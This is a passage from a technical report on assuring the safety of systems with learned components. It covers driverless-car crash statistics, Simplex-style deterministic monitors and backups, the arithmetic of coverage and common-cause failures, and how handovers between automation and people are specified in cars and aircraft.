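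A network retrained to deal with drift is a new part, and the old results don't automatically apply to it. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before its developers update it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if 80% confident, about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the original 69 million because the strong prior confidence applied only to the old version.

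A team can compare two versions with little effort by running them on the same recorded approaches and examining each sign that only the new one missed. It then needs new approaches for the final test, since developers may have used the old ones to choose between versions. Some system owners may not know that they have a new part, because suppliers of AI models may update them without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Owners can guard against unnoticed updates by recording the model version and regularly running a fixed set of tests.

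### What driverless cars have shown so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the most detailed public safety record of any learned system on the road. It compares its crashes with those of all human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The data below cover 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and rates are per million miles.

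| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 156 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 66 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% (77–86%) |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% (82–99%) |

The counts are calculated from the published reductions. The intervals are calculated from those counts using a standard method for rare events, and they treat the human rates as exact even though they are not. Waymo raises the human rate for injuries because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 73%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

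Other comparisons had similar results. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles. The human average is fairly easy to beat because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a stricter comparison over 25.3 million miles, using insurance claims. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven vehicles and 92% fewer than human-driven vehicles overall.

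The averages combine results that differ widely by crash type and city. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction in all injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles.

For serious injuries, the evidence is strong overall but weak in the newer cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta because its cars had no serious-injury crashes there in 5.4 million miles. At the human rate, they would have had about 1.2, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of having none. That chance is about 7% in Austin but less than 0.1% in Los Angeles, where the cars drove far more miles.

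Waymo's cars can't yet be compared with human drivers on deaths, because the company's published categories combine fatal crashes with serious injuries. The cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At the US rate that Zhao and colleagues use, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on all kinds of road, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in that distance. Even if the cars had caused none, they would still be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that they are as safe as people. Showing that they are 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles, according to a RAND Corporation study that Zhao and colleagues cite. Developers usually update their software while such miles accumulate, so the total would describe a series of versions rather than the one in use at the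 end.

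## Adding deterministic monitors and backups

Testing can't show that a learned part meets the strictest limits, but adding a deterministic monitor and a deterministic backup reduces how much designers have to show about that part. This works well when a simple rule can identify a dangerous output, but much less well when the danger is something the learned part failed to detect.

### The Simplex architecture and run-time assurance

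In each cycle, often many times a second, the learned part proposes an action, such as a steering angle. The monitor compares the proposal, or the state of the whole system, with written limits. If everything is within the limits, a switch passes the proposal to the motors or valves; otherwise, it passes the backup's action. Once the system is safely back within the limits, the monitor may return control to the learned part.

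Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. It began in the 1990s as a way to try out new controllers on running equipment. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) proposed protecting a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. Sha offered this as an alternative to having several teams write different versions of the software, and questioned the common belief that doing so makes software more robust. The simple controller can do much less than the complex one. For example, a learned controller might steer a robot quickly through a crowded warehouse while the backup can only stop it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex.

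In aviation the same idea is called run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM wrote its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3269, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It sets out how to use run-time assurance for functions that have not gone through the usual aviation development process. Developers can change the learned part after certification with less new paperwork, because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a cargo drone that has to stay over unpopulated land. If the drone crosses a set boundary, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

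### What the monitor, the switch and the backup must do

The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. Suppose a boiler is safe up to 10 bar, the pressure rises by 0.2 bar per second at full fire, and detecting the problem and closing the fuel valve takes 2 seconds. The pressure will rise another 0.4 bar in that time, so the monitor has to act at 9.6 bar or below. But if the boiler normally runs at 9.5 bar, small fluctuations will keep shutting it down. The designers can lower the running pressure, fit a faster valve or accept needless shutdowns. ASTM requires them to account for the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and recommends that they specify an acceptable rate of false alarms.

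The switch has to respond only to the monitor, pass on exactly one output at all times, and change over without jolting the system. Designers also have to prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth. A common remedy is to hand control back only when the system is well inside the limits.

The backup, which may be a person, must be able to keep the system safe starting from any state in which the monitor might transfer control to it, including the worst state the learned part could have created. Stopping is a good backup for a warehouse robot but useless for an aeroplane in flight. The ASTM standard therefore allows operation only in conditions where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the backup can recover from it. The standard calls this set of conditions "coverage", but this report uses the word for the share of dangerous failures that the monitor detects in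 time.

Monitors and backups should not depend on the learned part to report its own failures. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a traditional aviation design in which the main part detects its own fault and alerts the backup. This works only if the main part can detect its own failure, and a neural network that misses a sign usually can't.

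### Two working examples

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the pattern into two machines. In the first, a neural network balances a pendulum upright on the end of a rotating arm. The backup is a simple controller that computes the motor voltage from a fixed formula. The monitor calculates an "instability index",

$$V = x^{\mathsf T} P x,$$

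where $x$ lists the two angles and their rates of change, and $P$ is a fixed matrix. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced, and the researchers chose $P$ so that the backup can recover from any state in which the index is below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards falling, and the backup caught it.

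The monitor needs very little computing. Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond, while a round trip through the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. The monitor also checks that the network's answers arrive on time. It should predict the next state instead of waiting for it, because a bad command could in principle move the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. The researchers left this prediction out because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

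Their second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor. Its monitor uses lidar to measure the distance to walls and obstacles, lowers the speed limit as they get closer, and then stops the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another run, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course. The researchers had to keep the zones at the sides small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the two-metre-wide corridor.

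These runs show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they do not measure coverage. They also show that this kind of control suits the pattern because engineers can specify which angles or distances are dangerous, sensors can measure them, and a simple action makes the situation safe. The monitor doesn't need to diagnose the network's error.

The backup's abilities limit how freely the learned part can act, since the monitor has to intervene while the backup can still recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) relax this limit for mobile robots by providing several backups and working out during operation which states the backups can recover from. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

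### How much the failure rate falls

Let $\lambda$ be the learned part's rate of dangerous failures, $c$ the monitor's coverage and $q$ the probability that the backup fails when called. Some failures get through because the monitor misses them, and others because the monitor catches them but the backup fails:

$$\text{residual rate} = \lambda\,[(1-c) + c\,q].$$

Suppose the learned part fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 99% of these failures, and the backup fails once in 1,000 calls. The residual rate is

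$$0.001 \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about 1.1 failures per 100,000 hours, which is 91 times lower than without the monitor. Failures that the monitor missed make up 91% of the remainder.

This can also make testing much easier, but only if the team doesn't have to wait for failures to occur naturally. Showing directly that a system fails no more than 1.1 times in 100,000 hours takes about 270,000 hours of testing without a failure, while showing that the learned part fails no more than once in 1,000 hours takes only 3,000. But the team also has to show that the coverage is 99%, and for that the monitor has to catch about 300 failures in a row. At one failure per 1,000 hours, 300 failures would take 300,000 hours to occur naturally.

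Teams therefore inject faults deliberately, which is much faster but only measures coverage of the faults they thought of. Results also depend on the test environment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a robotic arm for grasping space debris. The arm's monitors detected injected faults, but tests on physical hardware revealed problems with requirements that the arm had seemed to satisfy in simulation.

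The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the monitor switches needlessly once every ten hours and each backup failure is dangerous, false alarms add 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 failures per hour. That is 1 in 10,000 hours, about nine times the residual rate from real failures. The table gives dangerous failures per million hours for this design and three improvements to it:

| Design | Monitor misses the failure | Monitor catches it, backup fails | Needless switch, backup fails | Total |
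|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| Original design | 10 | 1 | 100 | 111 |
| Coverage raised to 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 102 |
| Backup fails once in 10,000 calls | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| Needless switch once in 100 hours | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 |

Once false alarms are included, improving the backup or reducing false alarms helps far more than raising the coverage. Raising the coverage can even make the system less safe, because a more sensitive monitor usually produces more false alarms. In this example, going from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine failures per million hours, but one extra needless switch to the backup every 111 hours would cancel that benefit. With a monitor that switched needlessly about once an hour, the system would be no safer than with no monitor.

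These figures are too pessimistic if the switch can return control to a learned part that was working all along, and too optimistic if a needless switch is dangerous even when the backup works. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

The value of $q$ also has to reflect the conditions in which the monitor calls the backup. Suppose the backup brakes the vehicle and fails once in 1,000 calls on average, but once in 20 in heavy rain. If rain is also the main reason the learned part fails, most calls will come in the rain. Using 0.05 for $q$ raises the residual rate from real failures to about 6 per 100,000 hours, more than five times the original estimate.

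### Splitting an integrity level between two channels

Standards use a similar idea to decide how rigorously engineers must develop each part. ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, lets designers split a safety requirement between two independent channels and develop one or both of them to a lower integrity level. The standard calls this decomposition and allows the following splits:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
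|---|---|
| D (most demanding) | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

When a learned part has a monitor, the natural choice is to assign level D to the monitor and the backup, and QM to the learned part, which then needs only the normal quality process.

Splitting a level requires each channel to be able to meet the safety requirement by itself, and the designers have to analyse what could make both channels fail together. A monitor that catches only some of the dangerous failures therefore does not justify a QM rating for the learned part. The split does not relax the vehicle's numerical targets for random hardware failures. Pairs such as "B and B" are an agreed convention about rigour, not the result of a probability calculation, so a team still has to work out whether a statistical failure rate is acceptable.

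Aviation has a similar practice. In an example from Fenn and colleagues, a function needs development assurance level A, and designers assign level A to a simple monitor and level C to the complex part it checks. This suits functions that the aircraft can safely lose, since the monitor can disconnect the complex part but can't replace it. If the aircraft needs the function to continue, it also needs a backup. Nagarajan and colleagues state as a general rule for run-time assurance that the monitor, switch and backup all need the level that the complex function would need without them.

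The learned part still requires some work at the lower level. Fenn and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to show that a learned part has achieved any given level. ASTM also warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poorly designed function. A poor learned part would trigger the backup constantly, and the backup could fail each time.

### Why perception is harder to monitor

If a perception network misses an obstacle, its output gives the monitor nothing to reject, so the monitor needs its own way to detect obstacles. Sometimes a simpler method is good enough. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that uses lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm to detect that something is there, without identifying it. Under stated assumptions, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height is at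 least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The minimum height increases with distance, so the car has to drive slowly enough to stop within the range at which detection is guaranteed.

The researchers tested this in a driving simulator by making the learned system ignore an obstacle. They ran each test ten times:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle beside the lane |
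|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the lidar monitor | 0 | 1 |
| With the monitor and learned lane detection | 0 | 7 |

The monitor prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for harmless obstacles beside the lane. Letting the monitor use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries removed most of these stops. Ten runs without a collision would only support the claim that the collision rate is below about one in four runs, so the safety argument depends on the geometric proof, which assumes, among other things, that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move towards the car.

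Bansal and colleagues allow the monitor to use a learned output only if that output neither affects obstacle detection nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition. But lane detection and obstacle detection come from the same network and the same sensor data, so glare could spoil both at once. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this case, and that the risk is then higher than with the plain lidar monitor.

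Lidar can detect a no-entry sign as a solid object but not what the sign means, so the best deterministic check on the taxiing system's detector is probably a satellite position and a map. Suppose the map shows 95% of the signs and always triggers an alert for them. If the detector is equally likely to miss any sign, the map catches 95% of its misses, and the detector can be allowed to miss one sign in 250 instead of one in 5,000. But temporary signs, which aren't on the map, may also be the ones the detector is most likely to miss. If all the misses involve temporary signs, the map catches none of them and the limit stays at one in 5,000. The share of misses the map catches therefore depends on which signs the detector misses, and can't be worked out from the share of signs on the map alone.

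### Monitors that are themselves learned

If no written rule can identify a failure, designers may train a second network to do so. One common type detects images unlike those in the first network's training data. For example, it might flag a night scene as unlike the sign detector's training images and notify the crew that the alert is unavailable.

In safety-argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) place three guards around a learned component to check its environment, health and behaviour. Some of these checks can be deterministic, such as a test for a disconnected camera. But a check for unfamiliar images usually has to be learned, so it has statistical failures of its own. It therefore needs its own operating domain and failure budget, with separate limits for missed failures and false alarms.

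Both limits can be hard to meet. Suppose that 60% of the sign detector's misses occur on unfamiliar images and the learned monitor recognises 90% of those. It doesn't catch misses on familiar images, such as a faded sign in an otherwise ordinary scene, so its coverage is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. This would roughly halve the rate of missed signs, whereas 99% coverage can reduce it a hundredfold. If the monitor also rejected 1% of ordinary groups of 12 images, the crew would get about ten false warnings in 20 minutes of taxiing.

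The 90% is also hard to measure. Testers can collect images of snow, night and dirty lenses, but they could also add any condition they think of to the training data. The monitor is most valuable for conditions that nobody thought of, and testers can't sample those. Results from a list of known conditions may therefore overestimate the monitor's coverage in service.

Some control systems need a learned monitor because the region from which a backup can recover is too difficult to calculate exactly. Nesti and colleagues note that engineers can train a network to estimate this region, and they advise certifying the network in some way before relying on it. This may be easier than certifying a perception network, because engineers can check the estimate against simulations of the machine.

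### When two channels fail together

The calculations so far assume that the monitor and the backup don't fail for the same reason as the learned part. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. If some failures come from a common cause, the probability is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + [(1-\beta)p]^2,$$

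where $p$ is each channel's failure probability and $\beta$ is the share of failures that affect both. With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the result is about 5 in 100,000, or 50 times the figure for independent channels. Making each channel ten times more reliable would then make the pair only about ten times more reliable, instead of 100 times. For the shared failures to be no more frequent than chance coincidences, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.001.

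Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They ran every version on the same million test cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. At least two versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if the versions had failed independently.

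One program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 97 cases, and one from the University of Virginia failed on 94 of them. If programs with those failure rates had failed independently, they would have shared fewer than one failure on average. Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions might be less reliable than independence would predict, but not that they were useless. They later replied to critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

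AI models make similar mistakes to one another. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents from five vendors. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the number of test cases on which at least two programs failed with the number expected if they were independent:

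| Programs | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 (Pascal) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, 2026 (Pascal) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, 2026 (Python) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, 2026 (Rust) | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs had lower error rates than the students' programs, but in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The actual counts are almost the same in all three languages, which suggests that the agents had trouble with the same parts of the problem. Combining several versions still improved reliability on average. The experiment shows that using different vendors is not enough to make errors independent, but it doesn't give a value of $\beta$ for two image-recognition networks, because it tested programs written by AI models.

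A team can look for shared failures by running both channels on the same inputs. Suppose two sign detectors each miss 30 of 15,000 signs. If their misses are independent, the expected number of signs that both miss is 30 × 30 / 15,000 = 0.06. Even three shared misses would be strong evidence of a common cause, and would put $\beta$ at about 10%. But if none of the 30 misses were shared, the team could say with 95% confidence only that $\beta$ is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 misses with none shared. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

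Engineers therefore also have to search the design for common causes of failure, including shared sensors, power supplies, processors, training data and specifications. The rover's network and monitor both depend on one lidar, so a lidar fault could affect both. Giving the two channels different jobs helps, which is an advantage of Simplex over writing the same program twice. A camera that reads signs and a map that lists them are unlikely to fail for the same reason, since fog affects only the camera and outdated data affects only the map. But if both send their alerts through the same flight warning system, a fault in that system can block both alerts.

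## Changing the allocation when the mode changes

Many functions have different performers in different modes, so they have to be handed over while the system is running. An automatic backup can take over within milliseconds, but a person may need several seconds or never notice that they are supposed to act. Designers therefore have to specify the handover as well as the allocations before and after it.

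### What to specify for each handover

The specification covers six points: the trigger, who decides, how long the handover takes, what the receiver needs to know, what happens if nobody takes over, and when the function can return. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies most of these for cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour without further input from the driver. The table compares such a car with the no-entry alert, whose entries are illustrative.

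| What to specify | Self-driving car on a motorway | No-entry alert while taxiing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned event, such as the driver's exit, or an unplanned one, such as missing lane markings | Fog or darkness outside the detector's operating domain |
| Who decides | The car, although the driver can take over at any time | The pilot for fog, and a light sensor with a fixed threshold for darkness |
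| Time allowed | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop by itself | Until the aircraft comes within range of the next sign |
| What the receiver needs to know | That they have to drive, and why | That the alert is off and only the crew is looking for signs |
| If nobody takes over | The car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as stopping | A warning light stays on, and the alert stays off |
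| Condition for returning | The driver switches the system on again on a suitable road | Conditions have stayed within the domain for several minutes, and the crew switches the alert on |

The regulation also requires the car to prepare the driver to take over. When the car issues a takeover demand, it has to suspend any film or game on its own screens, and it controls the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see.

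### Fitting the handover into the time available

A handover has to finish before the system reaches the hazard. The formula for the taxiing aircraft's stopping distance, with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, also works for a car once it includes the time for detection and the warning:

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{warn}} + t_{\text{takeover}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose roadworks block the lane, and the car can recognise them from 250 metres away. Detecting them takes 1 second, giving the warning takes another, and the driver then takes 6 seconds to start braking at 6 metres per second squared.

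| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Driver takes over at 130 km/h | 398 metres |
| Driver takes over at 89 km/h | 249 metres |
| Car slows at 3 m/s² from 130 km/h until the driver takes over | 234 metres |
| Car stops by itself from 130 km/h | 145 metres |
| Driver takes 26 seconds to take over at 130 km/h | 1,120 metres |

At full speed, the car can stop in time but the driver can't. The designers could limit the speed to 89 kilometres per hour, or have the car start slowing down before the driver responds. Handing over at full speed and hoping the driver reacts quickly is the worst option, because it takes control away from the car, which could still have prevented the collision.

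Six seconds is a realistic time for a driver to take over from automation, but many drivers need longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour with no emergency ahead. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

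*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found a shorter average of 2.7 seconds. Mean times in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when using a handheld device. Many of these experiments gave people only a few seconds to take over, which may explain why people were faster than Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, who had no deadline.

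Drivers may drive badly at first after taking over from automation. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. Designers should therefore measure how long drivers take to drive adequately, as well as how long they take to touch the controls. They should also allow enough time for slow drivers, since an allowance based on the median would be too short for half of all drivers.

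### Who takes over at each level of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels that carmakers and regulators use, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in who performs the "fallback", the response when the system fails or leaves its operating domain.

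| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, and the driver supervises constantly | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system | A person who is ready to respond to a request |
| 4 | The system, within its operating domain | The system |

The fallback often ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, the person decides whether and how to reach that condition, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. Under an earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after its takeover request. Regulation 157 is stricter because it requires the car to minimise the risk itself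 if the driver doesn't respond.

At Level 2, the driver may get almost no warning before having to take over. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving with its driver-assistance system on along an expressway in China's Anhui province, where roadworks had closed the lane. According to data released by Xiaomi, the car was going 116 kilometres per hour when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, at about 97 kilometres per hour, and three people died.

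In that time the car covered roughly 60 to 120 metres. A driver who reacted in one second and then braked at 6 metres per second squared would have needed about 119 metres to stop, so the handover left little or no margin even for an attentive driver. In theory, Level 2 designs deal with this by making the driver responsible for noticing the roadworks before the system does.

The rules in force in December 2026 treat these levels separately. UN Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 systems, which "support – but do not replace" the driver (EUR-Lex text). Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 lane keeping and has 57 parties (United Nations treaty record). The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for cars that park themselves, as a step towards lifting the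 limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type.

A UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. A parallel technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

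*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a new requirement for features that rely on a person as the fallback. The system has to verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. Someone would therefore have to design and test a way to check readiness instead of assuming it.

### Emergency braking in the Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

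| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

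Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it failed to predict that Herzberg would cross the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. If maximum braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the system would apply it. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car only gradually, leaving emergency braking to the operator. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

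The operator had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The investigators named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Even an operator watching the road would have received no warning during the delay, and then had only 0.2 seconds to respond to the alert. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay, when it was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 miles per hour instead of 39, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. Uber had solved the false-alarm problem by moving the function to the operator, who could not complete it in the time left.

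### Where stopping is safe

A stopped car usually needs nothing further from its driver or software to stay safe, especially in a parking space or on a wide hard shoulder, but it is much less safe around a blind bend, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. Under the UN's draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, whether in its own lane, on the shoulder, somewhere off the highway or in a parking space. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping location or require companies to report a stop in one. Regulators could therefore receive records that count stops in dangerous places as successful fallbacks.

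An aircraft in flight needs forward speed to stay up, so its fallback has to keep it flying, find a runway and land. That requires working controls, enough fuel and a performer with nearly all the abilities of the one it replaces. A taxiing aircraft, like a car, can stop if the crew is unsure about a sign, but it can't safely stop on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

Some machines can stop and wait for help. *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation* (Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill) describes Mars rovers that put themselves into a safe mode. Controllers on Earth couldn't take over in an emergency, because a radio signal takes 4 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. By contrast, a nuclear reactor still produces heat from radioactive decay after its chain reaction stops, so it is safe only if another part of the system keeps cooling the fuel.

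A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when many need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the street for answers and added to the congestion.

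Average demand is a poor basis for staffing the fallback, because the events that trigger handovers often affect the whole fleet. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they handle 20 a minute. If a power cut produces 60 requests a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 20 minutes.

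### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive allocation

Designers can fix the allocation for each mode in advance or let it change during operation. In an adaptable system, a person chooses when to change it, as when a driver switches on lane keeping. An adaptive system changes the allocation automatically, for example by taking over routine control tasks when an operator seems overloaded.

The case for adaptive automation is that it can help people when they are busy and keep them practised when they aren't, but something has to trigger the change. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020) lists triggers based on the operator's command, condition or performance, the state of the system, particular events, or a combination of these. The operator's condition is the hardest to use, because a machine has to infer workload or fatigue from signs such as heart rate, and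 researchers don't agree on which measures are best.

Higgins and colleagues compared the guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to review control rooms with what a reviewer of an adaptive system would need. The guidance was adequate for checking how operators monitor the automation and detect its failures. It was inadequate in several other areas:

- when to choose adaptive automation instead of a fixed allocation, and how to assess an operator's role that keeps changing
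- how many configurations a system may have before operators lose track of them
- how long each configuration should last
- which triggers suit which systems, and where to set their thresholds
- how operators can override a change that the machine has started

These gaps cover most of the handover specification. The NRC can still review an adaptive design by modifying its existing criteria and requiring thorough tests, but applicants have no agreed design standard to follow. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* repeated the finding in December 2025 and again called for more guidance.

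The existing guidance recommends defining the possible roles in advance. This gives operators fewer combinations to learn and lets designers test each one. Higgins and colleagues would also acknowledge that letting operators adjust roles to the situation has benefits, although it takes effort when they may already be busy. For a safety function, a few predefined allocations seem better, because nobody can test a combination that an operator invents during an emergency.

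Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, propose a way to check such a design before anyone builds it. They start with a psychological simulation of a driver following another car. A learning algorithm presents the simulated driver with sequences of short and long gaps, records the responses, and builds a simplified model with 13 states and 52 transitions. A second program treats the drive as a game between the automation and everything it can't control, including the driver. It searches for a strategy that always prevents a collision, whatever the other side does within the model's rules. If none exists, the designers give the automation more control or improve the model of the driver.

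The resulting automation has three modes. It accepts the driver's acceleration when there is no hazard, gives a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high. Each mode has a condition for returning to a less intrusive one.

The method makes designers state what information the automation needs about the person, but its guarantee applies only to the modelled driver. The modelled driver always responds the same way to the same sequence of gaps, whereas a real driver's response can vary, for example if they are looking at a phone. The researchers tested one simple single-lane case without real drivers. They planned to use failures in the full simulation to correct the simplified model, but had not yet done so.

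### Learning when to defer to a person

A learned part can also decide case by case whether to answer or pass the question to someone else, which researchers call "learning to defer". In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained models to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who would receive the deferred cases.

Let $p_m$ and $p_h$ be the machine's and the person's probabilities of error on a particular case, $C$ the cost of an error, and $D$ the cost of the delay and effort of asking. The machine should defer when

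$$p_m C > p_h C + D.$$

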